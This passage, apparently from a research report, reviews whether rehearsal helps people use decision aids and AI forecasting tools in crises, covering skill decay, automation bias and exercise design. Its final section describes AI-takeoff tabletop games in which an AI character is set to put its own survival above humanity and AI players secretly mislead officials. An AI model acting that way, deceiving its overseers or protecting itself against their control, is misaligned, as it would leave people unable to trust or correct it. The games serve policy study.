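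The inquiry found that some responders did not know the plans, others had plans that were unclear or that they misunderstood, and some understood their plans but did not carry them out. It recommended that the services write action cards for commanders and control-room staff and train them to use the cards. It also asked national bodies to consider regular, highly realistic training in the stress and pace of an attack without warning, and called for systems to make sure that organisations act on what exercises reveal.

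### How many people use an aid without practising?

None of these studies directly reports how many unrehearsed people use an aid, but some of the published figures set a minimum.

In the Chinese survey, 426 anaesthetists had used a manual in a real crisis, but only 296 of all respondents had ever taken part in simulation training. So at least 130 of the 522 respondents without such training, or about a quarter, had used a manual in a crisis. Of the 410 people who had received a free copy, 289 had used a manual in a crisis, compared with 137 of the 408 who had not received one. Recipients had applied for their copies, so they were probably keener to begin with, but many of them evidently used the manual without simulation training.

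The American survey suggests the same. At 73 facilities, staff did not use the checklists in drills, case preparation, debriefings or study. Respondents at 39 of these (53%) still reported regular use in real emergencies. Some of the facilities, however, had trained their staff in other ways, which may have included practice.

Among Manchester staff who had missed the March exercises, 30 said they had followed their major incident plan, but only 18 reported practising it in the previous three years. At least 12 of those 30 therefore did not report any recent practice.

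These figures are self-reported, and some people may have practised in ways that the surveys did not ask about. But the strong claim requires a use rate close to zero among unrehearsed people. Even if half of the 130 Chinese anaesthetists were mistaken, the minimum use rate would still be about 12%. A version of the strong claim could still be true of teams, because an unrehearsed doctor may use a checklist only when a colleague who has practised takes it out. The consultant's account from Manchester fits that idea, but the surveys can't test it because none of them recorded who else was in the room.

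The weak form of the claim, that practice makes use more likely, has moderate support. Reported use was higher in American hospitals that made time for training, and it rose in Zhongshan after a competition in which teams practised with the manual. It barely changed in Chicago, where clinicians only heard lectures. Better management could explain the higher use in the American hospitals, and a national campaign could explain the rise in Zhongshan, but neither explains why an organisation in Manchester chose a draft plan that it had just tested. The hospital studies don't yet give a good estimate of the size of the effect, so an administrator can't tell whether a simulation programme or a better-designed checklist would lead staff to use the aid in more emergencies.

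## Does practice last, and does it carry over to an unscripted crisis?

Few organisations will face an emergency as soon after rehearsing for it as the Manchester hospitals did. The emergency may come years after the exercise and look quite different from the scenario. Rehearsal then helps only if its effects last and carry over, meaning that practice on one scenario improves performance in a different one.

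### A manual without the right chapter

The Center for Medical Simulation in Boston ran a trial with 304 practising anaesthetists working in teams. The researchers decided at random whether a team had an emergency manual in the room. In one simulated crisis, the patient reacted badly to a blood transfusion, a problem with its own chapter in the manual. In the other, low blood pressure resisted treatment and developed into septic shock, and the manual had no matching chapter.

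The researchers analysed 95 simulations by 51 teams. Teams with the manual did no better at diagnosis, treatment, communication or teamwork in either crisis. They may have handled cardiac arrest better. Their average rating for this was 1.3 points higher in the transfusion case (99% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4), but only 0.2 points higher in the septic shock case, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers could rate this skill in only some of the simulations, so even the transfusion result needs caution.

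Only about half the teams made substantial use of the manual, and most of them turned to it late, often after the patient's heart had stopped. Some teams stuck to a wrong diagnosis with or without the manual.

These results are much less encouraging than those of the earlier experiment with simulated surgical crises, in which teams with checklists missed far fewer lifesaving steps. *Using Emergency Manuals During Interprofessional Crisis Management*, the registration of a related trial, points out that earlier trials used crises designed to match a chapter, which may partly explain the difference. But a poor match can't be the whole explanation, because the manual made little difference in the transfusion case either. Teams may not have realised early enough which chapter they needed. That would also explain why they opened the manual after the heart stopped, since it is easier to notice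 that a patient has no pulse than to work out why.

The Boston trial varied whether teams had the manual, but did not compare teams that had practised with it against teams that hadn't. Practice might have led teams to open it sooner. The registration lists inadequate training as one possible reason for disappointing use, along with the manual's content and the way teams worked together.

### Pilots who know what is coming

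Airline pilots rehearse emergencies more than almost anyone, so they are a good test of whether practice carries over. Regulators require standardised scenarios for pilots' regular checks, so the emergencies are fairly predictable. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested airline pilots on three emergencies from their regular training: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly when the emergencies came in an unfamiliar form, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. They had practised the right actions mostly in situations where they knew which ones they would need.

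The same review describes a later experiment by Kinney and O'Hare, in which 22 pilots faced a simulated engine failure. Nobody crashed when they expected the failure, but 45.5% crashed or attempted to land on water when they had no warning.

A fright can impair thinking, but usually not for long. In laboratory studies cited in the review, people processed information less well for 30 to 60 seconds after a startling noise. That is a serious problem in a cockpit or during a cardiac arrest, but it matters much less to a minister who has two days to decide. The minister's main difficulty is more likely to be recognising the kind of problem.

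An experiment at Delft University of Technology suggests that a different kind of practice can help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each spent about half an hour practising 14 short runs with a failed engine or rudder. The researchers told one group what would fail and how to respond, and had them repeat near-identical runs. They told the other group only that something would go wrong, and explained the cause after the first attempt. This group's runs also mixed the different failures and varied the wind, the timing and the side on which the engine failed.

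All the pilots then took a surprise test at a different airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Slowing down to land was dangerous, because at low speed the uneven thrust could overpower the controls. The pilots had practised coping with uneven thrust but had to work out for themselves how to land with it. Nine of the ten whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten whose practice had been predictable. Four of the other eight lost control in the air.

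The second group probably learned a script through repetition. They could succeed in practice by carrying out the response they had just heard described, so they never had to identify the failure. The varied group had to identify failures repeatedly, and took longer to do so during practice. The wind and timing kept changing for them, but the relationship between thrust, speed and control stayed the same, so they had more reason to learn it.

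In another experiment, private pilots who reviewed the concepts behind landings and traffic patterns did better in atypical landings than pilots who reviewed the procedures. This also suggests that understanding carries over better than memorised steps.

The carry-over at Delft had limits. The pilots also took a test in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem unrelated to uneven thrust, and the two groups performed about equally well. So the varied practice had taught them about a family of related problems but had not made them better at handling surprises in general. The test also came soon after practice, with only ten pilots in each group. Because the researchers changed the predictability, variety and order of the runs together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

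For decision aids, the equivalent of a predictable run is an exercise in which the facilitator tells the players when to consult the forecasting tool. They learn to use it when told to, but get no practice in noticing that they need it.

### A technique that stayed in the simulator

Another Dutch project came closer to measuring whether people use a rehearsed aid in real life. The aerospace research centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a short mental routine for pilots who have just had a shock. The pilots relax physically, say aloud what they see, hear and feel, and then question their information and think through the consequences. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* reports that 40 pilots trained in the classroom and the simulator. Those who applied the routine gathered information more effectively after an unexpected event, and the combined training worked better than the classroom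 alone.

The pilots said they planned to use the routine in future. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a follow-up, only a small percentage had used it when they faced an unexpected situation at work. The review counts 19 trained pilots rather than 40, and few of them can have met a real surprise by then, so the result is only suggestive. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers trained people with an aid, saw it work in simulation and then asked about real use.

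Hancock and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the training was short, other crew members hadn't had it, and the routine wasn't part of standard procedure. More practice would address the first, and NLR also concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last. The other two are organisational. A pilot who describes what he can smell may confuse a colleague who has never heard of the routine.

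### How fast skills fade

The best-known review of skill loss is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), summarising it in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports that people lost almost nothing within a day of training, but that after more than a year without practice their performance fell by 1.40 standard deviations. A table in the dissertation gives 1.27 for the same decline. With either figure, an average performer would fall to about the level of the weakest tenth at the end of training.

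The long-term estimate is uncertain because only three results covered gaps of more than a year, while about half covered gaps of a week or less. The losses also depended on the kind of task, averaging 1.15 standard deviations for mainly cognitive tasks and 0.75 for physical ones.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06 for each month a skill goes unused. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after 13 months. Using the skill occasionally during the gap seemed to slow the loss of accuracy.

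These newer figures apply only to skills with a physical component, such as flying or giving chest compressions. Deciding whether to believe a forecast is a different kind of skill. The 1998 results suggest that it might fade faster, as does *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which found greater loss in tasks with higher cognitive demands. But the monthly rates do not measure how quickly people lose skill at using AI tools.

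Research on pilots gives a better idea of which skills last. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. How well they kept the cognitive skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. They also cite a 1971 study in which well-learned flying skills survived four months without practice, but pilots got worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations, both of which people need to do when using a decision aid.

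Studies of resuscitation show similar differences:

- Doctors trained on a simulator to full marks in heart ultrasound during cardiac arrest scored 41% lower after six months without practice, according to *Low Frequency, High Complexity*. They could still obtain the most important images. After monthly repetition they scored 19% below full marks.
- Among 205 medical students trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), average retention was 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months and 61% after 42 months. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* cites these figures from a cross-sectional study, so they may partly reflect differences between groups of students.
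- Schoolchildren kept their CPR skills for at least two to four months, according to *Skill retention after school-based CPR training*. They later tended to get worse at calling an ambulance and placing their hands, but the declines were not statistically significant.

Short, frequent sessions seem to work better than one long one. In a Canadian trial of 87 paediatric staff, summarised in *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, those who practised CPR at least once a month with immediate feedback performed better a year later than those who had traditional training. *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training versus annual full-day training* reports another randomised trial, in which staff who had short, frequent sessions did better after 12 months than those who had one full day, with the biggest gain in non-technical skills. The frequent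 group had presumably also practised more recently before being tested, which would account for some of the difference.

The evidence doesn't show a single best interval for repeating training. *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality* notes that European guidelines recommend repeating resuscitation training every two years, while some researchers propose shorter intervals. A systematic review, *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, found that spaced practice generally improved retention, but many of the studies had short follow-ups and several had a considerable risk of bias.

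These studies all measured how well people performed when tested, and none measured how much less often people use an aid as the months pass after a drill. A person can know how to use an aid and still not think of it, like the power company staff who forgot their emergency telephone system.

People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes early experiments in which psychologists taught themselves to type, stopped for years and then resumed. Their typing had got worse, but relearning it took less time. This is little help in a cardiac arrest, which leaves no time to relearn, but in a crisis that develops over weeks, an agency could give its staff an hour's refresher on the first morning if someone remembers to arrange it.

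### When the tool itself is replaced

Because developers often replace AI tools within months, officials can lose some of the benefit of practice without forgetting anything. Tatel describes psychologists' two main explanations for the loss of skills, which are that memories may weaken without use or that later learning may interfere with them. Interference could be a particular problem with AI tools, because officials who have used three versions in two years may mix up what each one can do.

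A new version is unlikely to make everything they practised useless.

| What people practised | After a new version arrives |
|---|---|
| Menus, commands and ways of wording a request | Often obsolete |
| The tool's known weaknesses | Unreliable until someone tests the new version |
| Thinking to ask for a forecast at all | Could persist |
| Who runs the tool, who checks it and who briefs the minister | Could persist while the same people are in post |
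| Comparing the answer with another source before acting | Could persist, though the details may change |

This division is inferred rather than measured. The Delft experiment gives it some support, because pilots applied a learned principle to a new combination of failures. The follow-up of the Dutch routine gives reason for caution, because pilots apparently didn't carry even a simple habit into their work.

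Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the habit of consulting an AI tool persists when the tool changes. One group of officials would practise with a tool and a similar group would not. Months later, both groups would face a surprise exercise with a different tool. If the first group consulted it no more often than the second, the habit had not persisted. The researchers should also count mistakes, because practice with the first tool might make people worse at using the second. Whether practice teaches people to spot a tool's errors is a separate question.

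### How often, and how varied

Suppose an agency's AI tool changes every six months and the agency holds one exercise a year, with no coordination between the two. If a crisis comes at a random time, the chance that staff last practised with the current version is 25%. With an exercise every three months the chance is 75%, and with one every month it is 92%.

The agency could do still better by holding a short session whenever the tool changes, which matters more than keeping to a fixed schedule. Staff would repeat a few old problems on the new version, note what had changed and update their instructions. Small updates might need only a message. If the tool stayed the same for a long time, staff would still need regular practice to avoid forgetting how to use it. Judging by the resuscitation studies, monthly or quarterly sessions are a reasonable starting point, though resuscitation is a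 very different skill.

Frequent practice doesn't have to take more total time. Twelve 20-minute sessions a year take each person four hours, half as long as one eight-hour exercise. But short sessions can't replace large exercises, because playing assigned roles and arguing with senior officials involve people who can't all meet every month. An agency would probably need frequent practice for the staff who run the tool and a larger exercise perhaps once a year.

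The Delft results suggest varying the problem while keeping the skill the same. One session might concern a cyberattack and the next a shortage of medical supplies. In both, staff would have to notice that a forecast would help, ask a precise question and check the answer. Organisers could also send the usual operator home or switch to a different AI tool without warning. Some scenarios should have no good match in the written guidance, as in Boston's septic shock case. In others, the tool should have nothing useful to add, so that staff learn to judge when to consult it.

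Too much variety too early could confuse people. The Delft researchers left open how much to vary practice and when to start varying it. Beginners probably need a few predictable runs first, so that they learn to operate the tool before they have to decide when to use it.

Principals have the least time for rehearsal, so it makes sense for them to practise the skills most likely to stay useful when the decision aid is updated. A minister with one hour a year for it would do better to practise asking for a forecast, hearing an adviser challenge it and making a decision than to watch a demonstration of the latest features.

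## Does practice teach people when to distrust an aid?

Officials who practise asking for forecasts will probably ask for them more often, but they may also become more willing to follow a wrong one. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, put part of the blame on an established habit of defaulting to the automated settings. The opposite mistake can be just as deadly. The American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected a computer output that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

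Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which reports an experiment on AI-assisted decisions, measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people's decisions matched, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that their decisions did not match.

In a hypothetical example, an aid gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. People working alone get 70% right, both among the questions the aid gets right and among those it gets wrong.

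| User | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Never consults it | 63 | 3 | 70 |
| Overrides it often, with poor judgement | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Overrides it seldom, with good judgement | 87 | 2 | 95 |

On yes-or-no questions, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. Users therefore do better than they would by always following the aid only if more than half of their overrides are right. The user with poor judgement catches half of the aid's errors but makes twice as many mistakes as someone who always follows it. An exercise that taught only suspicion could easily produce such users. The table gives all mistakes equal weight, but a user might reasonably override more often if following a wrong answer would be catastrophic.

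### Training with an aid that fails

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft to study over-reliance on automated aids. Participants supervised its life-support system, which controlled the cabin's gases, temperature and pressure. When something leaked or jammed, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Checking took effort because each reading disappeared after ten seconds and participants had two other small tasks to do at the same time.

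*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students first practised finding faults by hand. They then learned to use a diagnostic aid and were all warned that it might fail. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave these students feedback on what they had detected.

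The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of those who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice. The first group had learned about as much from a single real failure as the second had from training, so the main benefit of the training was that people made their first mistake where it did no harm.

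The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. They had learned to watch for faults that the aid missed, but not to question its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, trainees had experienced wrong diagnoses instead. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

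Another experiment tested 45 people on a similar task a week after training them. One group trained with a reliable aid, one with an aid that sometimes missed faults and one with an aid that sometimes misdiagnosed them. All three then faced both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust between the groups also disappeared during the test session, which suggests that experience with an aid soon outweighs what people learned about it in training.

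A forecasting tool can fail to warn of an event, which resembles a missed fault, or give a confident but mistaken forecast, which resembles a wrong diagnosis. An exercise in which the tool only goes offline gives no practice with either error, because everyone can see that the tool has failed.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, got more encouraging results in 2010 with 88 engineering students. All the students had passed a test of finding faults by hand and had been told to always check the aid's diagnosis. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 who had already seen it fail, 2 followed the final diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

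Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Checking can evidently become an empty routine, especially if people practise it as a list of things to click on. Organisers could guard against this by asking participants to say what the evidence shows before they decide.

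The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated aids, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. The Berlin results are compatible with this conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, since one early failure greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. But Reichenbach's students met both failures on the same day, with the same aid and the same kind of error, which is about the easiest test of whether a lesson lasts. The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis also ranged from about 20% to 75% across the laboratory's experiments, so no single rate is a reliable estimate of how often officials would err.

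### Does experience with AI in general help?

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience.

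People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it. This would be a problem for exercises, since a single afternoon with a tool might take officials from knowing nothing about AI to knowing just enough to be at their most credulous.

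The evidence that practice teaches people when to distrust an aid is fairly weak. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned, and few had a strong background in AI. Participants who changed their answers were also not necessarily over-relying on the advice, because the researchers chose at random whether it was correct, and it was right only about half the time. Trusting one's own judgement over such an unreliable aid looks sensible, but doing the same with a good forecasting tool could be under-reliance.

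The 2026 study repeated the task with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who receive some training in AI. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original public sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

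Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Asking how thoroughly a tool has been tested is a good habit for a minister, and it should carry over to other tools.

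Training may not explain the difference. Cadets differ from the public in motivation and in how they were selected. They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. People's measured background in AI did not significantly predict their errors once the researchers accounted for West Point attendance. The cadets had not rehearsed with this aid, so the study is about education more than practice.

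Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and conclude that avoiding over-reliance does not cure under-reliance. They describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). If they were all included, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may have agreed with it from the start.

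### Advice from a language model

Unlike the Berlin aid, an AI assistant can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and examined how much people relied on it after those discussions.

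When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. People trusted a good model from the start rather than gradually coming to trust it, and became more sceptical only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

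This is the best evidence for feedback in exercises, because the researchers varied the feedback while keeping the advice the same. Officials who use an AI tool for a whole day in an exercise without finding out which of its answers were wrong might learn nothing about when to doubt it. However, the participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and an adviser that is always wrong is easier to learn about than one that is wrong one time in ten. A tool that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of making no errors in five cases (0.9⁵).

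Using a language model can also make people overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. Those who saw a model's answer improved from 63% to 69% correct, but their average confidence rose from 67% to 78%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 4 percentage points to 9. The gap grew from about 6 points to 15 among those who also saw how confident the model was. An official affected in the same way would make somewhat better decisions but might be less willing to listen to a colleague who disagreed.

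Expertise only partly protects people from an aid's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The opening run of correct suggestions resembles a typical product demonstration, or an exercise in which the organisers make sure the tool works. The study had no comparison group without that run, so it can't show how much the run contributed.

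Doctors can also under-use a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians might have rejected its good answers or asked it poor questions, and practice would need to address each problem differently.

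*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI system as its answers become harder to check independently. This is a problem for forecasting, since nobody can look up whether a rival government will back down next week. Users can still check the facts behind a forecast, and the tool's design can make that easier. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. In exercises, officials could practise opening such links under time pressure.

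Checking with colleagues may not help if they all asked the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on errors in AI forecasting, points out that AI gives many people a single authoritative source that each consults privately, and that shared errors make a crowd's combined judgement worse. Three ministries with matching forecasts may all be repeating the same model's forecast. An exercise could teach this by giving every team the same wrong answer and letting them discover why they agreed.

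These experiments show that people can learn when to distrust an aid, but mainly after seeing it fail, and what they learn may apply only to the kind of failure they saw. None of the experiments put officials in a simulated crisis with a language model they had practised using.

### Practising without the aid

Armed forces sometimes train without the aid. Citing an officer in a large NATO military, Kayser-Bril reports in *Where the army does not use AI* that army units brought back training in navigation without algorithmic help after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The war had shown how easily an enemy can interfere with satellite navigation, so soldiers need another way to find their position.

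Wargames are a less clear example. A specialist at the German armed forces' planning office told Kayser-Bril that AI plays a very small role in them, mostly controlling individual units or analysing reports afterwards. Organisers usually forbid smartphones because the games involve secret information. Many games also use paper maps and a human referee, and they differ so much that converting each one to software would be expensive. Playing without AI may well keep officers' judgement sharp, but that isn't the main reason for leaving it out.

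Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for keeping manual skills. When an operator has to take over from automation, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Yet automation tends to remove the everyday practice that maintains that skill. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that aids improved performance, but people who had used the most automated aid did worse when they had to return to manual work.

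The opposing argument is that people should train with the aids they will have in a real emergency. When an aid is taken away in training, everyone knows it isn't working, but in a real emergency it may give wrong answers without any sign of trouble. For example, if an enemy jams a satellite navigation signal, the receiver shows no position and the soldier reaches for a map, but if the enemy fakes the signal, the receiver shows a false position. A soldier who has only trained with the receiver switched off can read a map but may see no reason to take it out.

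The two kinds of training complement each other, because people need some independent knowledge to recognise a false answer. The students in Berlin learned to find faults by hand before they used the aid, and without that skill the readings would have meant little to them. No group skipped this stage, so the experiments can't show how much it mattered.

The right balance between practising with and without an aid depends on how skilled people can become without it. Most soldiers can learn to navigate by map well enough to catch a large error in a navigation aid. Few ministers will ever forecast as well as the best AI systems, so overriding a forecast on a hunch will usually make things worse. They would get more from practising narrower checks, such as whether the tool answered the question they asked and whether it had data on that morning's events. Their staff should still occasionally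 practise without the tool in case the network fails.

### What an exercise needs in order to teach this

To teach people when to rely on an aid, an exercise needs planted errors, feedback on each case and a comparison of decisions made with and without the aid. A series of short cases is better for this than a long scenario with one big decision, which provides very little of it.

Suppose an official works through 20 cases in an afternoon, each time writing down an answer, seeing the tool's answer, making a final decision and then learning the truth. The organisers have made sure that four of the tool's answers are wrong. The official gets 12 cases right alone and 17 right after seeing the tool, having accepted two of the four wrong answers (50% over-reliance) and rejected one of the 16 right ones (6% under-reliance). The tool has clearly helped, but always accepting its answers would have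 got 16 right, and the one-case difference could easily be luck. Organisers would need to combine results from many officials or sessions to draw conclusions about the training. They should also give some people the cases without the tool, because writing down an answer first may make people reluctant to change it.

Feedback is harder to provide for forecasts. If the cases come from history, the AI's training data may include the outcomes, so organisers would need very recent or obscure events. They could also use real questions that will be settled within a fortnight, and start the next session with the results.

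The planted errors should resemble those the tool actually makes, so someone has to test each new version. They should include both missed warnings and confident wrong answers, because the Berlin students learned about one kind of error without becoming more careful about the other. If the errors are too obvious, people will only learn to spot planted ones.

If organisers plant errors at a realistic rate, people may see too few in an afternoon to learn anything, but a high rate could make them suspicious of a reliable tool. This problem is worse with more accurate tools. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Organisers could plant many errors in early sessions and few or none in later ones, and score people for rejecting good answers as well as for accepting bad ones.

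Exercise designers also need to tell participants afterwards which errors were planted and how often the tool is wrong in normal use. In Reichenbach's experiment, students who saw the aid fail at the start still trusted it less than the other students did, even after it had given many correct diagnoses in a row. That caution was useful in the experiment, but an official who remembers only that the tool failed in the exercise may not consult it in the crisis.

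## What AI-takeoff exercises practise

Takeoff exercises deal with a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, partly because AI does the research, or with a crisis that very advanced AI has caused. In the best-documented exercises, the players take on roles and argue about policy without using AI tools for forecasting or analysis.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games that three of them facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours, about four and a half hours each.

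A typical session has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its AI research capacity. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and they can keep their own choices secret. The facilitator then decides the results, sometimes with dice, and narrates what happened.

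Research follows a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on others. At the top is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe, and if it isn't, the story usually ends badly for everyone.

The facilitators call the AI-takeoff exercise a tabletop exercise, but it works like a wargame. For example, a company might sign a treaty promising to finish its safety research before advancing further, then keep advancing in secret. A rival that finds out by hacking might steal the results.

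Some patterns came up again and again:

- When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves until the end.
- Governments reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies automated jobs on a large scale.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI.
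- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, somebody often broke it.

No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

These patterns are weak evidence about the real world. The facilitators acknowledge that the same three people helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and drew the lessons. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Players were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America. The facilitators report that in the games China usually acted more consistently than the United States to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but this mainly shows how such players imagine China.

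The facilitators think the game can greatly change players' beliefs, and that people come away more ready to discuss very rapid progress, more aware of cybersecurity and more humble about planning. These impressions come from talking to players during and just after games, so on Kirkpatrick's scale they are evidence of reactions and learning, not of behaviour in a crisis. Mani and other researchers set out to evaluate the game's effects more rigorously with surveys and interviews.

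### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project built its exercise around its own forecast, *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The turns are much shorter than in Intelligence Rising, so players make decisions month by month.

The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised one version as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. Its scenario starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Players act as the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session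 lasts three to four hours, so it fits at most eight turns, which cover up to two years in the scenario.

Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a dozen-person exercise one afternoon in 2025 in which he played the AI. Others played the president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, which produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. The AI became more capable each round, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler noted that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he could.

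A person plays the AIs, so a president who asks them for advice is asking another player, who may have secret reasons to mislead. This could teach officials to consider whether an adviser has aims of its own. It is much less useful for learning when to trust a real forecasting system, whose mistakes may look nothing like a human player's lies. One person also cannot run a scenario hundreds of times in half an hour, as an automated planning tool could.

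### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and involve more people with government experience. In a post about the programme's first year, Girven, who works on it, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. If each session lasted two hours, that is about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human.

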